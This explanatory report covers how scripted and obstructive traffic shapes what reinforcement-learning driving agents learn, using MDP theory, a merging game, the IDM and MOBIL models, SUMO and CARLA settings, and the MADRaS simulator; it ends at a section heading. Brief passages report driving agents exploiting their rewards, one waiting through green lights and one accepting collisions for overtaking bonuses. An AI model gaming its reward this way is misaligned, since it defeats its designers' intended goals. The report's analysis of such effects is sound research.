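# How the behaviour of other cars shapes what a driving agent learns: reinforcement learning in obstructive traffic

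## How a car learns to drive among other cars

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. To apply this to driving, researchers let a simulated car drive, crash and start again, often many millions of times. They use simulators because crashes there hurt nobody and a simulator can run far faster than real time.

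Whoever builds a simulated road usually adds other vehicles and must decide how they behave. When a car tries to merge, for example, they may brake, keep their speed or close the gap. This report calls the car in training the learning car (many papers call it the "ego vehicle") and every other vehicle a traffic car. Scripted traffic consists of traffic cars that follow fixed rules and never learn. If the traffic cars always give way, the learning car can earn its reward by pushing in. If they block, cut in or stop without warning, it may become cautious or learn nothing useful.

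### Observation, action, reward

A driving simulator divides time into short steps. At each step, the learning car receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, such as arrival, a crash or a time limit. Training changes the car's policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions.

For example, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, start their episodes from traffic scenes recorded on real roads, each nine seconds long and divided into 90 steps. The observation is a list of 1,124 numbers covering the car's own speed and size, the direction of its goal, the position, heading and speed of up to 31 other road users within 50 metres, and the shape of up to 128 nearby pieces of road. The action sets how far the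 car moves forwards and sideways and how much it turns in the next tenth of a second, within limits that rule out physically impossible manoeuvres. The reward is +1 for coming within two metres of the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Training runs for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

That reward has no term for yielding, keeping a polite distance or edging forward to claim a gap. If the car learns to do any of these things, it is because they helped it reach the goal more often or crash less often among the vehicles it met.

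Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 60 per cent of its full value. Waiting for a reward therefore lowers the return even when the designer has set no penalty for time.

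Many driving studies use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to turn rewards into a better policy. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) cover around 100 papers that use the open-source simulator CARLA. They describe PPO as the dominant algorithm among those that learn directly from experience, without building a model of how the world responds, though many of the papers they list use other algorithms. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO at OpenAI. The car drives with its current policy for a while and records what happens. For each recorded action, PPO estimates the advantage, meaning how much better things went than expected in that situation. It then makes several passes over the record, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering that of the rest. A clip keeps each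 update small. With the usual setting of 0.2, if the old policy chose an action with a positive advantage 10 per cent of the time, PPO gains nothing by raising its probability above 12 per cent. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it.

### The other cars as part of the road

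The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward for each action in each state, a discount factor, a distribution of starting states, and a transition rule P(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In traffic, the state therefore has to include speeds as well as positions, since two snapshots with every car in the same place can lead to different futures if a car is moving faster in one than in the other. When the car observes only part of the state, as real cars do, the process is called partially observable.

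A Markov game extends the description to several agents. They all act at once, the next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward. Santara, Rudra and colleagues (2020) built their driving simulator MADRaS on this definition, treating traffic cars that don't learn as part of the environment.

Putting scripted cars into the world in this way is exact, and the reason takes one line of algebra. Write b for the action of a traffic car and σ(b|s) for the probability that its script produces b in state s. The true transition rule depends on both actions, P(s'|s,a,b). The learning car does not control b, so the probabilities it faces are an average over what the script might do:

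P_σ(s'|s,a) = Σ_b σ(b|s) P(s'|s,a,b)

Suppose a traffic car yields nine times in ten, and the cars always collide when it doesn't. For the learning car, this is equivalent to a stretch of road where moving forward ends in a collision one time in ten. The expected reward is likewise an average over the traffic car's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. With several scripted cars, b becomes a list of actions, one per car, and σ becomes the product of the individual scripts' probabilities.

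The reduced process is an ordinary Markov decision process with a single agent, so any single-agent algorithm, including PPO, applies to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states this as a proposition and adds that the optimal policy of the reduced process is exactly a best response to σ, meaning the policy that earns the most reward when the other cars behave according to σ. Training against scripted traffic is therefore a search for a best response to the script, and the agent learns to drive well in a wider sense only to the extent that doing so earns reward against that script.

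As *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) points out, a game with several players usually has no policy that is optimal whatever the others do, so an agent can generally only search for the best policy against particular opponents. Its score also depends on those opponents. In a small worked example by Garrido-Merchán, a player earns 6.71 against one particular opponent, but no policy in that game can guarantee more than 4.74 against an opponent who plays a best response.

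*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) explains that if the other agents' scripts depend only on the current state, those agents amount to fixed noise in the transitions. At least one best response then uses no memory or randomness and always takes the same action in a given state. A car driving among such scripts therefore doesn't need to remember what a particular driver did three seconds ago.

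The reduction covers even scripts that ignore the learning car. In *DriveMLP* (2026), the surrounding vehicles replay recorded paths whatever the learning car does, because the reward compares the car's path with the one a human driver took in the same recording. That comparison would become meaningless if the traffic reacted. But replay also limits what the car can learn. Creeping forward to open a gap never works among unresponsive cars, so no best response includes it. Replayed cars can even hit the learning car from behind, so Cornelisse and colleagues count the collisions that the learning car caused separately.

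### A merging game

A game with two choices on each side shows how a best response depends on the traffic. The learning car has reached the end of a slip road and can go or wait. The other car, coming up on the main road, yields or blocks. The payoffs to the learning car are invented for illustration:

| | Other car yields | Other car blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning car goes | 10 | −100 |
| Learning car waits | 5 | 3 |

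The learning car does best when it enters a gap that the other car leaves open, and it crashes if it goes when the other car blocks. Waiting is safe but slow, and even slower if the other car blocks.

Let p be the probability that the other car yields. Going earns 10p − 100(1 − p) on average, which is 110p − 100. Waiting earns 5p + 3(1 − p), which is 3 + 2p. Going is better when

110p − 100 > 3 + 2p, that is, when p > 103/108, or about 0.954.

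At p = 0.99, going earns 8.9 and waiting earns 4.98, so the best response is to always go. At p = 0.90, going earns −1 and waiting earns 4.8, so the best response is to always wait. A passenger watching a handful of merges might not notice any difference between these two kinds of traffic.

When a car meets traffic unlike the traffic it trained in, over-confidence loses it far more than over-caution. A car trained where everyone yields learns to go. If it then drives where half the drivers block, it earns −45 per merge, 49 points less than the 4 it would have earned by waiting. A car trained at p = 0.90 learns to wait, so among drivers who always yield it earns 5 per merge when it could have earned 10.

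The threshold also depends on the reward. If the penalty for a crash is C instead of 100, going is the better choice when p exceeds (3 + C)/(8 + C). That is about 0.72 for C = 10 and 0.995 for C = 1,000. A car can therefore learn to be pushy or timid in the same traffic, depending on the penalty the designer chose.

Training also adds sampling error, because the learning car isn't given p and has to estimate the value of going from the merges it has tried. At p = 0.90, about one in eight runs of 20 merges contains no block, and from such a run the car would overestimate the value of going, putting it at the full 10.

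The simulated junction in *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference* (2021) closely resembles the game. The learning car turns right into a stream of scripted cars. Conservative drivers yield when it moves in front of them, but aggressive drivers ignore it and hit it. With the payoffs in the table, a car that could not tell the two types apart would do better to wait if as few as one driver in twenty were aggressive.

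A learning car would do better if it could tell types of driver apart, but it cannot directly observe features of a script such as the driver's type or a timer that makes a traffic car stop every half minute. The reduction needs to be amended for such features. By Garrido-Merchán's proposition, when scripts have an internal memory that the learning car does not see, the car faces a partially observable process with that memory as the hidden part. Past observations then become useful, because a driver's behaviour so far is evidence about what it will do next.

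### When the other cars learn too

All of this assumes that σ is fixed. If the traffic cars are also learning, σ changes from one update to the next, and so does P_σ, the transition rule the learning car is adapting to, even though the road stays the same. Garrido-Merchán points out that simultaneous learning always violates the assumption behind the reduction, so the usual proofs that an algorithm will settle on an optimal policy no longer apply. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, or the moving target. Unlike ordinary noise, it does not average out with more data. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that the drift comes from the structured learning process of the other agents, which is partly a response to what the first agent does.

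The merging game shows that the drift can end in either of two outcomes. In this version, the other car also loses 100 in a crash and loses a little time whenever it yields, and both cars begin by choosing at random. Going is then worth −45 to the learning car and waiting is worth 4, so it learns to wait. Half of the other car's blocks end in a crash, so it learns to yield. Now both cars are holding back, and either would earn more if it alone changed. If the learning car changes first and starts to go, yielding remains the other car's best response, and the learning car earns 10 per merge. If the other car changes first and starts to block, waiting remains the learning car's best response, and it earns only 3. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other, and the road does not determine which one the cars reach.

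Many current systems train in traffic that changes as the car learns. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes self-play in the simulators GIGAFLOW and GPUDrive, where one shared policy drives every vehicle in the scene, so the traffic around the learning car changes whenever the policy improves.

### Habits of the road and habits of the traffic

A trained policy might slow before junctions, leave a certain gap, and go or wait at the end of a slip road. Some of these habits come from the road layout, signals and physics in P, and others come from the other cars' behaviour, σ. During training the car experiences only the two combined, in P_σ, so it may be impossible to separate them from within the training run. For example, if traffic always blocks one lane and a barrier closes another, the car learns to stay out of both. If the other drivers change, avoiding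 the first lane may no longer make sense, even though the car still has to avoid the barrier.

The reward is a third source of habits, easily mistaken for the other two. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained a well-known CARLA driving agent and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The reward function gave the agent reward at every step for holding the desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Because lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, the agent could collect more reward by skipping the green and standing still through another red. An observer might have mistaken this for caution about crossing traffic.

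An experimenter can find out which of a policy's habits depend on the traffic by keeping the road and the policy fixed and changing the other cars. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) did this on 1,000 crowded scenes in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and is zero for any scene in which the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. A policy trained by self-play with PPO scored 59 when the same kind of policy drove the other cars. It scored 45 among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, and 37 among replayed human drivers. The researchers conclude that such policies overfit to the opponents they trained with.

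The fall from 59 to 37 slightly overstates the effect of the training traffic, because a rule-based planner that had never trained against other cars also fell, from 29 to 21. Replayed traffic may be harder to drive in. But SMART, a model trained to imitate recorded human driving, rose from 34 among the self-play cars to 38 among the replayed humans. The roads were the same throughout. Experiments with obstructive traffic can help show which of a learning car's habits come from the roads and which come from the other cars.

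## What makes traffic obstructive, aggressive, uncooperative or adversarial

Another car may be in the learning car's way by accident, out of self-interest or on purpose. The reason matters because drivers can respond differently to the same move. Edging forward may get an attentive driver to brake, but it has no effect on a driver who isn't looking, and a driver who wants to keep the learning car out may speed up.

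Five terms describe such traffic:

- Obstructive traffic takes up road space or time that the learning car needs, whatever the reason.
- Aggressive drivers accept small gaps and high speeds for the sake of their own progress.
- Uncooperative drivers do not yield where yielding was possible and would have helped.
- Unresponsive cars do not react to the learning car at all.
- Adversarial cars choose their actions in order to make the learning car do badly.

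"Obstructive" describes an effect on the learning car, while "aggressive", "uncooperative" and "adversarial" describe how another car behaves. The terms can overlap, but an aggressive driver who is nowhere near the learning car does not obstruct it.

To tell these kinds of traffic apart, it helps to ask whether the other car reacts to the learning car, whether it pursues a goal of its own, and whether it gains when the learning car fails. A scripted car doesn't gain anything, so the last question becomes whether the designer wrote its script to make the learning car fail.

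| Case | Reacts? | Own goal? | Gains from failure? | Terms that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | No | No | No | Obstructive, unresponsive |
| Slow driver | Yes | Yes | No | Obstructive; uncooperative if there was room to move over |
| Distracted driver at constant speed | No | Yes | No | Unresponsive, uncooperative; obstructive if the learning car needs the space |
| Driver who closes a gap to return to a safe following distance | Only once the learning car is in front | Yes | No | Obstructive, uncooperative |
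| Driver who closes a gap to keep the learning car out | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Obstructive, uncooperative, often adversarial |

A distracted driver who fails to yield is uncooperative, because the driver could have yielded and the definition does not depend on what the driver noticed. A parked car is not uncooperative, because nobody is in it to yield.

Two drivers can close a gap with exactly the same movement but for different reasons. One has dropped too far behind the car ahead and speeds up to restore the usual distance, just as the learning car is about to merge. The other speeds up because they see the learning car. In a simulator, an experimenter can tell them apart by removing the learning car and running the scene again, since only the first driver will still speed up.

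A driver who deliberately shuts the learning car out may only be protecting a place in the queue. That driver wouldn't mind if the learning car merged behind, but an adversary would try to prevent that too. Yan and Liu (2026) argue in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that the objectives of real road users are hardly ever identical or zero-sum (where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss). If so, fully adversarial traffic is a poor model of ordinary drivers and is mainly useful for training and testing.

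### Following the car ahead: the Intelligent Driver Model

Much scripted traffic follows the IDM. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. In the formula, dv/dt is the car's acceleration, v is its speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and Δv is the speed at which it is closing that gap:

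dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The 1 in the brackets stands for full acceleration a, which the car uses when it starts from rest on an empty road. The term (v/v₀)^δ reduces the acceleration as the car nears its desired speed v₀. The exponent δ is usually 4, so at half the desired speed the car has lost only a sixteenth of its acceleration. The term (s\*/s)² makes the car brake when the actual gap s is short compared with the desired gap s\*, and halving the actual gap quadruples this term.

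The desired gap has three parts. The minimum gap s₀ is the space the car leaves when traffic is standing still. The product vT is the distance the car covers in its time gap T. The last part grows when the car is catching up with the one ahead, and depends on b, the braking the driver finds comfortable.

A few changes to these numbers produce different drivers. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, suggest these values for motorways:

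| | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ (km/h) | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Time gap T (s) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum gap s₀ (m) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable braking b (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The time gap alone can decide whether a learning car has room to merge. If a car follows another at the same speed of 8 m/s, with a minimum gap of 2 m, Δv is zero and so is the last term of the desired gap. A time gap of 0.5 s then gives a desired gap of 2 + 8 × 0.5 = 6 m, and a time gap of 1.5 s gives 2 + 8 × 1.5 = 14 m. A learning car 5 m long would have 0.5 m to spare at each end in the shorter gap and 4.5 m in the longer one.

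The gap at which the car settles is somewhat larger than the desired gap. When s equals s\*, the braking term is exactly 1 and cancels the full acceleration, but the term for the desired speed is still there, so the car keeps slowing slightly. It drops back until the terms balance, which happens at

s = s\* / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

With a desired speed of 50 km/h, the settled gaps are 6.4 m and 14.8 m. With a desired speed of 30 km/h, which is barely above 8 m/s, they grow to about 15.5 m and 36 m. Lowering the desired speed may therefore make merging much easier, even if the time gap stays the same.

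The IDM responds only to the car directly ahead, so an IDM car on the main road won't slow down to let in a learning car waiting on a slip road. Once the learning car has moved in front, however, the IDM car brakes, harder than b if necessary. Treiber and colleagues describe the model as accident-free for this reason, although cars with realistic braking limits can still crash. A learning car could do well in such traffic by forcing its way in and leaving the others to brake.

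IDM cars with aggressive settings even brake less hard when the learning car cuts in. Suppose it cuts in 7 m ahead of an IDM car when both are doing 8 m/s and the IDM car's desired speed is 50 km/h. The IDM car brakes at 4.4 m/s² with the other normal settings in the table, but at 1.5 m/s² with the aggressive ones, because its desired gap is then 9 m instead of 14 m.

Kesting and colleagues also let a driver's settings change during a journey. In their model of frustration, time spent in a jam gradually raises the driver's time gap to as much as 1.8 times its usual value. That would increase the 14 m desired gap to 23.6 m, so these frustrated drivers leave more room for a merging car. The learning car can't see how long another driver has been in the jam, which is one reason past observations are useful.

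### Changing lanes: MOBIL

The IDM controls only speed, so many simulations combine it with MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". MOBIL calculates each car's acceleration before and after a possible lane change, then applies two tests.

Under the safety test, a driver may not change lanes if the car behind in the new lane would have to brake harder than a limit, which Kesting and colleagues set at about 4 m/s². A MOBIL driver therefore would not cut in 7 m ahead of the normal driver above, but could cut in at that distance ahead of the aggressive one.

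The incentive test asks whether the change is worth making:

(ã_c − a_c) + p [(ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o)] > Δa_th

In this notation, from *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022), c is the driver considering a lane change, n is the follower in the new lane and o is the follower in the old one. A tilde marks the acceleration after the change. The threshold Δa_th, typically about 0.2 m/s², prevents changes that gain almost nothing. The politeness factor p sets the weight given to the two followers.

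Suppose a slow driver would gain nothing by moving over, but doing so would let the car stuck behind accelerate by an extra 1 m/s². With a politeness factor of p = 0, the slow driver's incentive to change lanes is 0, and the driver stays put. At p = 0.5 the incentive is 0.5 m/s², which exceeds the threshold, and the driver moves over. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes this effect as a "pushy" driver inducing a slower one to change lanes.

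With a negative p, harm to others counts in favour of a lane change. Suppose a change gains the driver nothing and reduces the followers' combined acceleration by 1.3 m/s². With p = −0.5, the score is 0.65, and the driver changes lanes purely because doing so hinders the followers. The safety test still limits how hard the lane change can make the new follower brake.

*Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) calls negative values of p aggressive, though by the definitions above they are adversarial. In Radar Lab's *traffic generation*, a guide to setting up traffic in CARLA, "aggressive" means a shorter following distance and a higher speed. The "aggressive" drivers in the junction experiment described earlier ignored the learning car and hit it, which makes them unresponsive. Results about "aggressive traffic" are therefore comparable only if the underlying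 settings are similar.

*Exploratory Study in Calibrating the Politeness Factor of MOBIL* (Taguiam, Pacson and Palmiano, 2019) estimated p for real drivers in the Philippines and found that a negative value did not always mean that a driver intended to disadvantage others. The study's "thwart" drivers were making mandatory lane changes. A driver whose lane is about to end may have to cut in, however polite they are.

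### Settings in SUMO and CARLA

SUMO is an open-source simulator for road traffic. In CARLA, a component called the traffic manager controls the background cars. The table draws on SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* and CARLA's *Traffic Manager*.

| Behaviour | SUMO | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructive | A scheduled stop or a low top speed | A speed well below the limit |
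| Aggressive | A short time gap (tau), lcAssertive above 1, high lcSpeedGain | A short distance to the car ahead, a speed above the limit |
| Uncooperative | lcCooperative at −1, lcCooperativeSpeed at 0 | No dedicated option; ignoring other cars also stops yielding |
| Unresponsive | carFollowModel.ignoreIDs, naming the learning car | Ignoring all other vehicles, or one in particular |
| Adversarial | No dedicated option | No dedicated option; a forced lane change can stage a single cut-in |

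Adversarial traffic requires either a script that targets the learning car or an opponent trained against it. The MADRaS simulator comes with several kinds of obstructive traffic car.

By default, SUMO's lcCooperativeHelpTime setting makes drivers yield to a car that has been unable to make a necessary lane change for 60 seconds. Unless the experimenter disables it, traffic meant to be uncooperative may give way to a learning car that waits.

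At junctions in SUMO, jmIgnoreFoeProb sets the probability that a driver ignores a vehicle with right of way. SUMO makes a new random draw at every simulation step, so at ten steps a second, a value of 0.05 gives a driver about a 64 per cent chance of ignoring such a vehicle at least once within two seconds. By default, drivers can ignore only stationary vehicles, and raising jmIgnoreFoeSpeed lets them ignore moving ones too.

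According to SUMO's documentation, a higher value of lcAssertive makes a driver accept smaller gaps when changing lanes, because the simulator divides the required gap by this value. A driver who needs 12 m at the default of 1 needs 4 m at a value of 3 and 20 m at 0.6. *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization* (Lin, Xie and Liu, 2024) gives the opposite direction, stating that a lower value makes a driver accept smaller gaps and change lanes more aggressively.

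In *lcAssertive*, a 2021 reply on SUMO's user mailing list, SUMO developer Jakob Erdmann confirms the documented direction of the parameter's effect. A user had mixed cars set to 1 with cars set to 0.6, and saw fewer lane changes as the share of cars set to 0.6 grew. Erdmann explained that cars with lower values need larger gaps, which are hard to find in dense traffic.

Lin and colleagues randomised their traffic by drawing lcAssertive, a SUMO lane-changing parameter, from the range 1 to 5. By their description, these drivers would be less aggressive than SUMO's default, but under SUMO's rule nearly all of them accepted smaller gaps than the default driver. Their learning car was therefore exposed to more aggressive traffic than they described.

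CARLA's options are coarser, but they can vary from car to car. An example in CARLA's *Traffic Manager* gives each vehicle its own random chance, between 0 and 50 per cent, of ignoring traffic lights. Cars can also be too cooperative without being designed to be. According to the same page, a vehicle already in a roundabout may yield to one that is trying to enter, so a car trained in this traffic could learn to push its way into roundabouts.

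### From helpful to hostile: social value orientation

MOBIL's politeness factor weighs other drivers' accelerations. Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, extends the idea to rewards of any kind. Psychologists measure it by asking people to divide something, such as money, between themselves and another person. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, apply it to drivers by expressing it as an angle φ:

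utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

At 90° a driver is what Schwarting and colleagues call altruistic, and cares only about the other driver's reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and weighs both rewards equally. At 0° the driver is egoistic and cares only about their own reward. At −45° the driver is competitive and tries to maximise their own reward minus the other's. At −90° the driver would care only about reducing the other's reward.

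For angles between −90° and 90°, dividing the formula by cos(φ) gives own reward + tan(φ) × other's reward. This has the same form as MOBIL's incentive test, with tan(φ) in place of the politeness factor p. A politeness factor of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 27°, and a factor of −1 corresponds to −45°.

An invented example shows how a continuous scale can produce distinct kinds of behaviour. A driver on the main road can keep going, which leaves both cars' rewards unchanged. Braking to let the learning car in lowers the driver's reward by 1 and raises the learning car's by 3. Speeding up to shut it out lowers the driver's reward by 1 and the learning car's by 3. The driver values braking at −cos(φ) + 3 sin(φ), which is positive when tan(φ) > 1/3, or above about 18°. Likewise, speeding up has a positive value below about −18°. Drivers in between keep going, so a small change in the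 angle changes a driver's behaviour only if it crosses one of these thresholds.

The result also depends on what counts as the driver's own reward. If losing a place in the queue reduced that reward by 2 and closing the gap reduced it by only 1, even a perfectly egoistic driver would close the gap. An observer who left the queue out of the calculation would mistake this driver for a competitive one.

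Research on automated driving often uses only the part of the scale from selfish to altruistic. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) keeps φ between 0° and 90° because its car should yield to pedestrians when necessary. *RACE-SM* (2024) uses the same range in the reward for a merging car. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that the best angle for traffic as a whole lies between the two extremes, so more altruism isn't always better. Designers of hostile traffic need the negative angles that these studies leave out.

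Schwarting and colleagues estimated the angles of real drivers from 92 recorded merges on a US motorway. In one merge, a driver on the main road at first seemed egoistic and left too little space. A few seconds later the driver dropped back, and the estimate became more prosocial. After the other car had merged, the driver closed up again and the estimate returned to egoistic. Letting the angle change over time also improved predictions of the cars' positions. Compared with a model that ignored interaction, it reduced the mean squared error by 25 per cent, while using the best fixed angle for each driver reduced it by 18 per cent.

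They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others. As with the "thwart" drivers in the Philippines, this may partly reflect their situation, since a driver on a slip road has to merge somewhere.

Drivers' accounts also suggest that cooperation varies with circumstances. *The ripple effect of driving behaviour* (Tennant, 2016) reports a survey of nearly 9,000 people, 87 per cent of whom agreed that being helped by one driver might make them more likely to help another later in the journey. About 55 per cent admitted that being impeded could make them less helpful, or even lead them to impede someone else. A script that gives each driver a fixed angle leaves out such changes.

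### Can one number measure obstruction?

Social value orientation comes closest to a single scale, but it doesn't cover unresponsive drivers. An egoistic driver at 0° will still brake to avoid a crash, because a crash would harm them too, but a distracted driver won't. The angle can't describe that difference because it measures what drivers want, not what they notice.

An experimenter could instead measure obstruction by its effect, such as how much reward the learning car loses compared with driving on an empty road. This puts every kind of traffic on one scale, but the ranking of traffic types depends on the task. A slow driver holds up a learning car behind it, but may make it easier for one to cross in front. Short time gaps between cars leave less space for merging, but let a lane carry more cars, which helps a learning car already in it.

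The order also depends on the learning car's policy. Suppose one policy stops behind anything in its way and another steers around obstacles and pushes into gaps. A car following the first policy never gets past a parked car, but a distracted driver delays it only until that driver has passed. A car following the second gets around the parked car easily but may crash into the distracted driver. Since training changes the policy, the same traffic can move up or down the scale as the car learns.

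A single difficulty level is more useful when it changes one setting on one road for one task, such as the time gap in a merging exercise. A difficulty parameter λ that changes several settings at once also puts traffic in order of difficulty, but the designer chooses that order, and a higher λ is not necessarily harder for every learning car.

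## A simulator with obstruction as a setting: MADRaS

MADRaS (Multi-Agent Driving Simulator) is an open-source simulator for training cars by reinforcement learning. Its developers list eight ways to make a driving task harder, including raising the "level of obstructive behavior" from the traffic cars. In their published experiments, however, they varied the number of traffic cars but did not compare different kinds of behaviour.

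Two of the developers, Abhishek Naik and Anirban Santara, built the first version as interns at Intel Labs in Bangalore. In a 2018 post announcing its release, Santara and colleagues complained that most open-source simulators let researchers control only one car and gave the others preprogrammed behaviour that was hard to change. In the full 2021 description of the simulator, Santara and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA also lets researchers control other cars, but they argue that it mostly varies what the learning car perceives and offers less variety in how the other cars behave.

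### Learning to overtake in TORCS

MADRaS builds on The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS), which dates from 2000. In *Overtaking Maneuvers in Simulated Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kaushik, Prasad and colleagues (2018) had already used TORCS to teach a car to overtake. The car first practised keeping to its lane for 2,000 episodes. The researchers then added four other cars with random speeds between 10 and 160 km/h, and trained the learning car for another 1,000 episodes with a reward for getting ahead.

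They tested it on 18 tracks. On average across the tracks, it passed all the other cars in 92 per cent of episodes when there were four of them and 56 per cent when there were nine. It often hit other cars, and was colliding with one in an average of about 10 per cent of time steps with four cars and 8 per cent with nine. The reward helps explain this, because passing a car earned a bonus of 2,000 points and a collision deducted 1,000, so the agent could gain points overall even if it hit something on the way past.

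A car trained on overtaking without first practising lane keeping still couldn't overtake after 4,000 episodes. It drove straight into the cars ahead and pushed them off the track. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that it spent its first 1,000 to 1,500 episodes learning to stay in lane, and that by then the random variation in its actions, which they reduced as training went on, was too small for it to discover overtaking. If so, reducing the variation more slowly might have helped even without a separate lane-keeping stage.

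In *Parameter Sharing Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Multi Agent Driving Behaviors*, Kaushik, Phaniteja and Krishna (2018) trained six cars at once on the same track, each with its own policy. The three at the front learned to drive, but the three at the back kept hitting the cars ahead, were penalised and learned not to move. When all six shared one policy and pooled their experience, they learned to drive together, although at least one car was in a collision in about 11 per cent of time steps.

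### How MADRaS works

The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) credits MADRaS with filling a gap by offering environments for several learning cars as well as for one. MADRaS does this with a server that runs TORCS and calculates the physics in steps of 0.002 seconds. Each car, learning or scripted, is a client, a separate program that exchanges messages with the server. Every 0.02 seconds, the server collects an action from each client and updates the race. A learning car can finish its episode while others are still driving, and the server restarts once they have all finished.

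A learning car can either control its steering, accelerator and brake directly, or choose a speed and a position across the track and let a simple controller work out the steering and pedals. Santara and colleagues trained one car of each kind on the same track, where both covered about three quarters of a lap on average. On 19 other tracks, the car with direct control averaged 14 per cent of a lap and the other car averaged 71 per cent. In the experiments with traffic, the learning car chooses a speed and position, and each choice lasts five steps, or a tenth of a second.

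MADRaS comes with six sample classes of traffic car. The last column of the table lists what a learning car can't predict, even with access to the traffic car's script.

| Class | Behaviour | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ConstVelTrafficAgent | Keeps a set speed and position across the track | Nothing, once its speed is known |
| SinusoidalSpeedAgent | Keeps its position while its speed rises and falls in a sine wave | Whether it is about to speed up or slow down |
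| RandomLaneSwitchAgent | Changes lanes at random while driving | When it will next change lanes |
| RandomStoppingAgent | Stops at random while driving | When it will next stop |
| DriveAndParkAgent | Drives to a set place and parks there | Where it will park |
| ParkedAgent | Stays parked in a set place | Nothing |

An experimenter can set a traffic car's target speed, its starting distance along the track and its position across the track, from −1 at the right edge to 1 at the left. Another setting, the collision time window, describes the car's "collision region". The name suggests that a longer window makes the car react earlier to a possible crash.

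All six classes can obstruct a learning car. They share a template with methods for avoiding collisions and staying on the track, so they can respond to their surroundings to some extent. But none has a rule for letting another car in or for deliberately making the learning car fail. An experimenter who wants polite or adversarial traffic has to write a new class from the template.

MADRaS can randomise the number and positions of traffic cars in each episode. Varying the number can make its effect hard to separate from the effect of the cars' behaviour, because an episode with N traffic cars uses the first N listed in the configuration file. Suppose the list has four parked cars followed by four that stop at random. The learning car then meets the stopping cars only in episodes with at least five traffic cars. If it does worse in those episodes, the cause could be either the extra cars or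 the way they drive.

### The eight axes

The developers designed MADRaS for curriculum learning, in which a car trains on a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty. They say that an experimenter can raise the difficulty along eight axes "in well defined steps". Their six experiments use these axes unevenly:

| Axis | Use in the experiments |
|---|---|
| 1. Number of learning cars | One in Experiments 1 to 5, two in Experiment 6 |
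| 2. Number of car models to drive | One model against two in training (Experiment 2) |
| 3. Number of tracks | One track against two in sequence (Experiment 3) |
| 4. Number of traffic cars | Four or five in training, three to nine in testing (Experiment 5) |
| 5. Level of obstructive behaviour | No comparison |
| 6. Target speed of the learning car | 100 km/h in Experiments 1 to 3, 50 km/h in Experiment 5; no comparison on the same task |
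| 7. Randomness in the effects of actions | Three levels (Experiment 4) |
| 8. Noise in observations | With and without (Experiment 4) |

Unlike the number of traffic cars, the fifth axis has no unit. Santara and colleagues don't rank the six classes or say which settings would raise the level of obstruction. A parked car blocks the same piece of road throughout, which gives the learning car time to plan a way round. A car that stops at random blocks the road less often but may do so just as the learning car closes in. Which is harder to get past depends on the width of the road and how closely the learning car follows.

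Harder training doesn't always produce a better driver, even where an axis has a numerical scale. In Experiment 4, Santara and colleagues tested every car with noisy observations and strong random disturbances to its actions. A car trained without either covered 38 per cent of a lap on average. One trained with weak disturbances covered 12 per cent, and one trained with strong disturbances covered 64 per cent. Santara and colleagues give a single result for each setting, so luck in training may account for part of the difference.

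### Experiment 5: passing cars that park

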